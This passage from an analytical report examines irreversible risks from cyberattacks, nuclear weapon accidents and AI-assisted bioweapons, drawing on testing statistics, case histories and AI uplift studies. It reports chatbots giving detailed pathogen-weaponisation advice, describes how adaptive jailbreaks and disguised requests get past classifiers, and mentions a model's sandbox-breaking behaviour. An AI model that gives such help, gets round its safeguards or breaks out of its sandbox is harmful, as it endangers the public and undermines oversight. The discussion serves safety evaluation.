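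In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko put regular backups near the top of his list of priorities for ordinary organisations and left defence against foreign states to armies and intelligence agencies. He also said that engineers can prove small systems correct, including those that run reliable backups, though nobody can do this for a giant operating system. This seems to be an important qualification, because a society can tolerate failure in most of its computers more safely if it secures the few it needs for recovery to a much higher standard.

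These replies largely answer the objection about rare events, since Odlyzko expects one to happen, but they do less to show that the outcome would be tolerable. Unlike a solar storm, a hostile state could time its attack for the coldest week of the year and destroy the backups first. General resilience also helps only with harm that someone can still repair. Odlyzko says that protection against bioterrorism differs little from protection against natural pandemics. That is plausible for hospitals and vaccine factories, but people would die before either had much effect.

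### What the victims could not get back

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the personnel files of 4.2 million people and the background check records of 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The forms for these checks cover debts, drug use, mental health and foreign friends. The hackers, whom American officials linked to China, also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

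Nobody can replace stolen fingerprints the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. The agency said at the time that there were few ways to misuse fingerprint data, but that this could change as technology developed. Congress required the government to provide the victims with identity protection until at least the end of September 2026. That may help with fraud, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from using what it knows about who has a clearance and who has debts.

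The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare did both repairable and irreversible damage. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance claims for a large share of American patients. When it shut down its systems, doctors and pharmacies went unpaid for weeks, and some were at risk of closing. UnitedHealth lent them billions of dollars and gradually restored the service. But the hackers had also copied records on about 190 million people, more than half the population of the United States. The company paid a $22 million ransom, partly to protect the data, but it could not confirm that every copy had been deleted, and a second gang later claimed to have the files.

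The hackers had entered through a remote access portal that lacked two-factor authentication, as UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress. Odlyzko had asked why nothing terrible followed from neglecting two-factor authentication. Five years later something fairly bad did, though it was still far from the disaster that the experts had predicted. He had already said in the interview that companies that lost large databases of personal information now saw they should have invested more. More broadly, he thinks most of the loss of privacy comes from companies that collect data on purpose, so better security would not restore it. That may be right about privacy in general, but it is little comfort to patients whose diagnoses were stolen.

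Cyberattacks can also lead to deaths. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and more than 1,700 planned procedures. Because blood matching had slowed, they also ran short of type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients without matching. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

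The harm from the Synnovis attack was irreversible but bounded. The laboratories recovered over the following months, and most of the patients eventually had their operations. Societies already tolerate some deaths from other kinds of hospital failure, and hospitals without computers would probably lose more patients than hospitals with insecure ones. But the people harmed had no say in how much Synnovis spent on security, and no chargeback can compensate a patient who has died. Comparing this harm with storms or other dangers does not settle how much of it is acceptable, because much of it might have been cheap to prevent.

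### Where private insurance stops

Johansmeyer (2025) argues in *Bad decisions have consequences* that recovery from cyberattacks depends on insurance, because victims need money quickly to restore their systems. He also says that the cyber insurance industry is still in its infancy.

Insurers can spread losses well only if the losses do not all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will hardly ever face more than 20. If the firms all run the same software and one attack can hit them all, the insurer could face 1,000 claims, or $100 billion, at once.

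Merck, an American drugmaker, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance for losses from NotPetya. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from hostile or warlike action by a government, and governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in May 2023, holding that the exclusion did not extend to a cyberattack on a company that had no part in any military action. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case, so there is still little precedent on the question.

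In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude certain attacks by states from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusion had to cover at least those attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or defend itself. Ordinary ransomware remains insurable. Whether the exclusion would apply to an attack like NotPetya is arguable, because NotPetya disrupted banks and ministries in Ukraine but the harm to Merck was mostly financial. The exclusion makes sense for an insurer that could not survive paying every policyholder at once, but it removes cover for the events in which recovery would be hardest to finance.

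Governments then come under pressure to step in. Johansmeyer (2024) noted in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that the US government was considering a public backstop for catastrophic cyber losses, and thought the idea might be hasty. Britain had to improvise after a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at the end of August 2025 stopped production for about five weeks. Many of its suppliers had no other large customer and began to run out of cash. In late September the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to the company to help protect the suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that grades cyber events, estimated that the attack cost £1.9 billion in total and affected more than 5,000 British organisations.

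Jaguar Land Rover has to repay the loan, and taxpayers lose money on the guarantee only if it fails to. The guarantee still moved some of the tail risk from private lenders to the public. It may also encourage other large companies to spend less on security or insurance if they expect similar help.

A rich government can manage a loss of that size, and probably one fifty times larger. Past attacks give good reason to expect that companies and countries will recover financially from very large cyberattacks, though some individuals will not recover what they lost. They are much weaker evidence about an attack that shut down power, payments and hospitals across a whole country for weeks, which nobody has yet faced. Money would then matter less than how long people could manage without heat, medicine and clean water, and whether engineers could restart the grid in time.

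## Nuclear weapon safety: what near-certainty requires and what testing can show

A country that owns nuclear weapons cannot wait for an accidental explosion before improving the design. The United States has therefore tried since the 1950s to establish in advance that such an explosion is extremely unlikely. The limits it adopted in 1968 are a real example of an assurance-level guarantee, at least on paper, though many American weapons still did not meet them twenty years later.

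A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use and never at any other time. These aims conflict because each added safety switch could itself fail and turn the weapon into a dud, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' safety devices. For this reason, he writes, the armed forces often resisted new switches.

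Crews kept the nuclear core of early bombs separate until shortly before use, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside, which made the weapons quicker to use and suitable for missiles but meant that safety depended on switches. An officer briefing President Eisenhower in 1958 said the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

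### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out pins that should have stayed in place until the crew removed them. One bomb then went through most of the steps of a real attack. Its power came on and its parachute opened. When it hit the ground it sent the signal to fire, but one switch, still in the "safe" position, stopped the signal.

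That type of switch was not very dependable. In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) quotes a film Sandia made for its own staff, which mentions 30-some incidents in which such a switch had operated by accident. He also estimates that the explosion would have spread fatal levels of fallout over nearly a thousand square miles.

On the other bomb, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts, which the bomb needed to explode. That bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion, because its parachute had not opened and so a battery never started. A 1987 Sandia review says the bomb's conventional explosive went off, while Weaver says there was no explosion.

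Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, discussed the accident in a 1969 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The bomb had four safety mechanisms, but one did not work in the air and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, so the four were far from independent.

### The limits of 1968

Officials first tried to decide how many accidental nuclear explosions the public would tolerate. A 1957 study proposed that expected American deaths per year from these accidents should be comparable to those from natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, by Martin Hellman of Stanford University, describes this premise without endorsing it. Weaver reports that the resulting limits were one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for the smaller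 atomic bombs. The study treated accidental atomic explosions as if only their average harm mattered, and a yearly chance of one in 125 gives about a 33% chance of at least one explosion in 50 years.

Later requirements often set a limit of one in a million without saying whether it applied to each weapon, each year or each accident. Carl Walske, the defence official who chaired the committee responsible for such requirements, saw that if the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the national risk would be about one in a hundred. William Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that this risk was clearly unacceptable to anyone in authority. A limit of one in a billion per weapon would reduce the national risk to one in 100,000, which the officials thought they could probably defend.

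Walske set the new limits in a letter of March 1968, quoted in Raymond Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012). In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million for each weapon exposed. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming.

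Walske also required every weapon to be one-point safe. A bomb's conventional explosive has to go off in a precise way to start a nuclear explosion, but in a crash or fire it would probably start at a single point. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to four pounds of TNT or more must be below one in a million.

Weapons that meet these limits are unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion even over many accidents. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. If each had involved four complete weapons that met the one-in-a-million limit, the chance of any nuclear explosion would have been about one in 8,000.

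### How a design can support such numbers

Sandia's engineers could not list every possible accident, so they looked for features that would keep a weapon safe in accidents they had not foreseen. They called the result Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

The design first surrounds the parts that can start a nuclear explosion with barriers that keep out stray electrical energy. But a genuine command must still get through. Older switches responded to an ordinary 28-volt current, which a short circuit in a damaged aircraft could supply. Newer switches, called strong links, respond only to a complex pattern that fire, lightning or broken wiring is extremely unlikely to imitate. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch. Sandia's *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) describes the pattern's purpose as unambiguously communicating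 the intent to detonate.

A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier or switch. The designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot explode without and that fails well before the barriers do. Wolfgang compares the strong and weak links to a steel lock and an ice cream bar in a fire, where the ice cream melts before the lock softens.

Finally, the engineers combine several safety subsystems. Two independent subsystems that each fail one time in a thousand together meet the one-in-a-million limit, and a third brings the figure to one in a billion. The engineers have to use the design to justify treating the subsystems as independent, as they do for fire, where the same heat could weaken both strong links. Their argument depends on a few physical facts, such as the temperatures at which particular parts fail, and they can check these in a laboratory.

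### Two decades below the standard

Walske wrote in his letter that the new limits should not add to the time or cost of developing weapons. Stevens and his colleagues soon found that they could not calculate whether existing weapons met the limits. When they burned and crushed components, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group mounted the damaged parts on a board to show visitors, some of whom became very angry.

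In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. According to a National Security Archive (2022) summary of Stevens' history, the response was mostly delay. A further review found that four weapon types needed urgent attention, and that for some accidents nobody could say how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials reasoned that because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, they could do more studies and make improvements gradually. Weaver reports that only about half of the stockpile had the new safety design in 1990.

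Stevens also describes a safety figure that looked like an assurance-level guarantee but had little evidence to support it. In 1972 the Army presented the figure for an anti-missile system, and Walske asked how his limit of one in a million had become weaker and whether the evidence supported even the weaker figure. Nobody answered until Stevens said that the figure might hold in normal conditions but that nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident. The Army had calculated the figure with a computer program meant for normal conditions. A closer study found that a single electrical fault could trigger the launch circuits of one of the missiles.

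The standard therefore came partly from near misses, and the United States was lucky to have the chance to learn from them. Setting a numerical standard was useful even before the weapons met it, because engineers who had to justify a probability of one in a million discovered how little they knew. They might not have discovered this if they had only promised to make weapons "safe enough".

### What clean tests can show

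Engineers could not simply have tested complete weapons until they were confident. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the formula for repeated risks gives (1 − p)^n as the chance of n clean trials in a row. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

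A bound of one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. A bound of one in a billion per hour, a typical goal for the most critical aircraft systems, needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 340 years.

The rule also shows why Sandia split its safety systems into parts. About 3,000 tests without a failure can support a claim that a device fails at most once in a thousand times. Wolfgang notes that testing a single device to support a one-in-a-million claim would use up far more parts than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons.

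Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the problem for software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about 1.1 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 computers at once would reduce the wait for a first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

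Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could reach the target faster. They used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. After the first fix the program still failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug (coincidentally close to the earlier figure). For the other five programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Penetrate and patch has the same limitation, at least when people look for holes at random, because the common holes turn up first and each one that remains takes longer to find.

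The two authors also could not avoid the problem by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Different programmers can make the same mistake, and showing that they almost never do would again take an impractical amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. By that reasoning, if nobody knew anything about how nuclear weapons worked, about 80 years without an accidental nuclear explosion would support only a roughly even chance of another 80. Littlewood later wrote, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can claim for software on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According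 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international standard for safety-critical electronics also accepts that testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

This problem seems partly avoidable for AI models, because a developer can run three million prompts through a classifier quickly and cheaply. Butler and Finelli found that such fast testing helps with systems that receive few inputs in normal use. But somebody still has to judge whether each result was correct, and the tests have to resemble real use, which is very hard to achieve for deliberate misuse.

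### Attackers do not choose at random

Suppose that one possible prompt in a billion gets past a classifier. Testers who tried three million random prompts would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. If they found none, they would conclude, correctly, that fewer than one random prompt in a million succeeds.

An attacker tries a prompt, looks at how the model responds, and adjusts the wording. Once he finds a prompt that works, it may succeed nearly every time until the developer blocks it. The testers' bound still holds for random prompts, but because he doesn't choose his at random, it is almost no help in estimating his chance of success.

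Testers can count attackers instead of prompts. If 100 skilled teams try to break a safeguard and all fail, the 3/n rule suggests that at most about 3% of such teams would succeed. A bound of one in a million would require three million such teams, all failing. A safety case for AI misuse could include this useful evidence, but it applies only to similar teams with similar time and tools. Later attackers may have help from better AI systems, and they can build on each other's work. When outside testers find no universal jailbreak in classifiers such as Anthropic's, the result shows how hard the task was for those testers.

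The nuclear weapons programme has mostly treated deliberate acts as a separate problem. Walske's limits cover faulty components but not sabotage. To prevent deliberate misuse, a 1961 Sandia report recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone. Stevens also worried that the training manuals taught people too much about how the weapons worked, and recommended giving the manuals to fewer people.

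The Polaris submarine missile shows why this separation was necessary. A safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member might launch a missile by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. A random accident might never have damaged the shields in the right way, but someone who understood them could damage them that way on purpose. The Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes. Sandia National Laboratories says it now uses "threat-independent" principles for weapons security because adversaries' abilities keep changing.

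### What could replace testing

Designers have other ways to justify a very small probability, such as relying on a physical limit. Crews kept the nuclear core of early bombs separate from the rest of the weapon, so no sequence of electrical faults could cause a nuclear explosion. An AI developer can try something similar by leaving the most dangerous biology papers out of a model's training data. This limit is weaker because the model may infer some of what is missing, and a user may supply the papers.

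A designer can also keep a system simple enough to analyse or prove correct. *Design for Validation*, by Sally Johnson and Ricky Butler, argues that engineers must plan for this from the start, since mathematical proof and reliability analysis become unmanageable when too many parts interact. A large AI model has billions of adjustable numbers, set by training rather than by a designer, and many of them can affect any given answer. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody has written a definition of dangerous biological help precise enough to serve as one.

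Separation of parts is more useful, and AI developers already use it when they put classifiers around a model. A classifier can catch an answer the model should have refused to give. But classifiers are themselves AI systems, often trained on similar examples, so a disguised request may get past both. Developers can make the service block all answers if a classifier crashes, which is a kind of weak link. This doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the classifier keeps running and gives the wrong result.

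AI models have no close equivalent of the strong link's special signal, which works because accidents don't produce it and only an authorised crew can send it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist can type the same question, so a prompt's wording does not reliably show intent. A cryptographic key issued to an approved laboratory would be a closer equivalent. Engineers might be able to prove that the program checking such keys is correct, since it can be small and conventional, but they could not prove in the same way that the laboratory had hired only trustworthy people.

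A developer could therefore give strong assurance for some of the systems around an AI model, such as its access controls, but at present nobody can do the same for the model's refusals or for a classifier's classification of requests by their meaning.

### Would such a standard forbid too much?

A one-in-a-million standard for every technology would rule out much that people value, including most software. Even the nuclear weapons programme did not claim absolute safety. A 1959 Sandia study described weapon safety as a matter of "playing percentages" and accepted that weapons had to give up some safety to be useful. Stevens wrote that the public should understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

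Aviation strengthens this objection. Airliners with computerised flight controls carried passengers even though nobody could test the software for 340,000 years. Regulators relied on how the engineers had designed and checked it, and the aircraft have been very safe. Insisting on statistical proof would have grounded them and probably saved no lives.

But an air crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can usually find and correct the cause before many more crashes happen. Regulators could therefore begin with expert judgement and improve on it as flights accumulated, which isn't possible when even one failure is unacceptable.

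The nuclear limits were also narrower than the objection implies, since they applied only to accidental nuclear explosions. In 1966 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of them went off and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation but did not give up its nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI could leave most misuse to ordinary safeguards and require much stronger evidence for help with biological weapons. But a developer that could not supply that evidence would have to restrict who could get such help or withhold it from everyone, including legitimate researchers.

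## Biological weapons: does one successful misuse lead to catastrophe?

"A single misuse" of AI in biology can mean that a model gives one dangerous answer, that someone completes one weapon, or that one attack starts an epidemic. These events differ greatly in how often they are likely to happen and in how much anyone can still do afterwards. People who demand near-certainty from AI safeguards often argue that a single misuse in biology could never be undone, which could refer to any of the three.

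### From an answer to an epidemic

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who test AI companies' products. Several chatbots gave these experts detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable anyone to do real-world harm.

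A malicious person who receives such an answer still has to obtain materials, do laboratory work that often fails, and figure out why it failed. Most people would probably give up or make something that didn't work, and some would attract the attention of a supplier, a colleague or the police. Anyone who did make a working weapon would still have to use it, and the attack might infect only a few people.

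Each stage depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year who want to cause mass death each get a useful answer, that one in 1,000 of them completes a weapon, and that one weapon in ten starts a large epidemic. Each answer then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an epidemic, but with 100 answers a year, the chance of an epidemic is about 1% each year and roughly 40% over 50 years. With these numbers, a developer could truthfully say that almost all its failures were harmless even though the total risk was far too high.

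The developer also has little control over the later stages. A bank can still reverse a payment after missing a fraud, but an AI company that misses a dangerous request has to rely on other people to stop what follows, and they may not know about the threat.

### Agents that spread and agents that don't

Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, and toxins and nerve agents are not infectious. An attack with any of these can be terrible, but it mainly harms the people it reaches directly, and doctors can treat some of the victims.

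With a contagious agent, the harm also depends on R, the average number of other people each patient infects. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each original case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. A hundred original cases would lead to about 200 in total if R were 0.5, and about 1,000 if R were 0.9. If R is above 1, cases can keep multiplying until people change their behaviour or become immune.

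R depends on how people respond as well as on the pathogen. In 2003 health workers stopped the first SARS virus without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating patients, after it had infected about 8,000 people and killed 774. An outbreak of a contagious agent can therefore be limited, but nobody can guarantee the limit in advance.

COVID-19 shows roughly how much harm a virus can do when containment fails, whatever its origin. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. These include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The virus probably killed fewer than one in 100 of the people it infected. A pathogen that spread as easily and killed a larger share could do more damage, though people would presumably take stricter precautions.

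### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, wanted to kill on a large scale and had its own laboratories, members with scientific degrees, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s its members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but investigators have found no deaths from these attempts. The anthrax was apparently a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

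The sect did more harm with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack injured thousands of people and killed 14, one of whom died of her injuries 25 years later.

Money, equipment and intent evidently did not make up for the sect's lack of biological skill. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe, a researcher at the pandemic prevention nonprofit SecureBio, calls the lack of the right expertise one of the major reasons past attempts failed. This is somewhat reassuring about the past but less so about the future, because an adviser who could explain what had gone wrong might have given Aum Shinrikyo the help it needed. The sect also turned to a different weapon when its biological attempts failed, so the barriers to biological weapons did not protect its victims.

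The anthrax letters of 2001, which came from someone who did have the skill, infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had sent them on his own. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

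If the FBI was right, the sender had years of training, a well-equipped laboratory and legitimate access to the pathogen. Yet the letters announced that they contained anthrax or told the reader to take antibiotics, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Doctors treated the survivors, health officials advised about 10,000 people who might have been exposed to take a long course of antibiotics, and contractors cleaned the contaminated buildings. The deaths were irreversible, but the harm was limited because the disease did not spread between people.

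Skill, equipment and a wish to kill very large numbers of people therefore seem to occur together rarely, though two cases are too few to show how rarely. Governments with enough trained staff, most notably the Soviet Union, have made biological weapons, so the barriers are not physical limits like the separated cores of early nuclear bombs.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI supplies the missing skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet.

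The participants had to complete five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and did not tell participants which methods or materials to use. They left the models' safety classifiers off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well safeguards would block it. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

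Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference far too small to attribute to AI. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That result narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

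The researchers then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

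Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would be wrong because success on one task is not independent of success on the next, and some participants are better at laboratory work than others. The researchers estimated 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12% with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists in 2025, but weak evidence against a smaller effect.

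How much a smaller effect would matter depends on the risk without AI. In the earlier illustration, making completed weapons 1.4 times as likely would raise the 50-year chance of an epidemic from about 40% to 51%. If the yearly chance without AI were one in 10,000, the same uplift would raise the 50-year chance only from 0.5% to 0.7%. The trial measured neither the risk without AI nor the uplift for an actual weapon, so its results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

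The trial probably made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a criminal. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from beginning to end. In other ways the trial made the work harder. The participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had at most 156 hours of laboratory time, whereas an attacker might spend years on the problem.

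The AI group may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of its members never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Another problem was that the models were often wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This weakens the trial as evidence about later models, because although a chatbot cannot easily give a novice manual skill,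 developers can reduce its mistakes and have strong commercial reasons to do so.

One of the trial's leaders wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Developers have released several more generations since. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026.

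### Novices do better on paper

AI helps novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had non-experts write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus and reported the findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

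| Source | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task | 1.4 times the success rate (estimated) | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| AISI | Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |

The last row compares odds, which makes the effect look larger than a comparison of probabilities would. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the share. Even so, both computer-based studies found an effect too large to be chance.

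Zhang also found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, yet the models often did better alone than with a novice. The novices were evidently not getting everything they could from the models, so better training for users or a better interface might increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

AISI makes a stronger claim about laboratory work than Hong and colleagues do. It reports from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the randomised trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The two findings are hard to reconcile because AISI gives no numbers for its laboratory studies. Its finding about heavy users also doesn't show that the model caused their success, since the most determined people may ask the most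 questions. AISI cautions in a companion article, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher can give.

### Known weapons and novel ones

AI developers cannot wait for a perfect trial before they release a model, so they rely on thresholds and expert judgement. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop and deploy a new kind of weapon.

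The first threshold is mainly about how many people could attempt an attack. The second is about how bad the worst attack might be, because doctors may have no vaccine, treatment or test ready for a new agent.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether its model Claude Mythos 5 passed the CB-1 threshold, but treated it as though it did and applied the corresponding safeguards. Three months later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities and could "meaningfully help" someone with basic training make a known weapon. These judgements don't contradict the 2025 trial, because the models are newer, the threshold allows for precaution, and Anthropic based its judgement of Mythos 5 on expert reviews, written exercises and automated tests.

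Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The model was weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious mistakes, but it could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success. Anthropic rated the resulting catastrophic risk as low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

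The most worrying result came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using LLMs, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, and nobody tested their plans in a laboratory or a field.

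Anthropic reached the same conclusion about later models. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported the release of a stronger model in November. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes that model's system card as saying that no plan in one exercise had ever scored more than three out of ten for feasibility.

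Thezvi, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed its conclusion. He also doubted that its method would catch a dangerous model in advance. The complaint seems fair, since the nuclear limits of 1968 at least gave engineers a specific number to meet.

Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2 during 2026, and describes the change as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires that a model can functionally replace world-leading specialists. The new wording is more precise but appears harder to meet. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances might well have met the old threshold.

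### What recovery can and cannot do

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first fully tested vaccines that December. Earlier vaccines had taken far longer. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. But about two-thirds of the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 came in 2021, when vaccines already existed, partly because many countries had to wait for doses.

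Governments and vaccine makers now hope to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a great improvement, but if cases doubled every week and nobody slowed the spread, ten cases would become about 200,000 in that time. Distancing, masks and isolation would have to hold the numbers down until the vaccine was ready.

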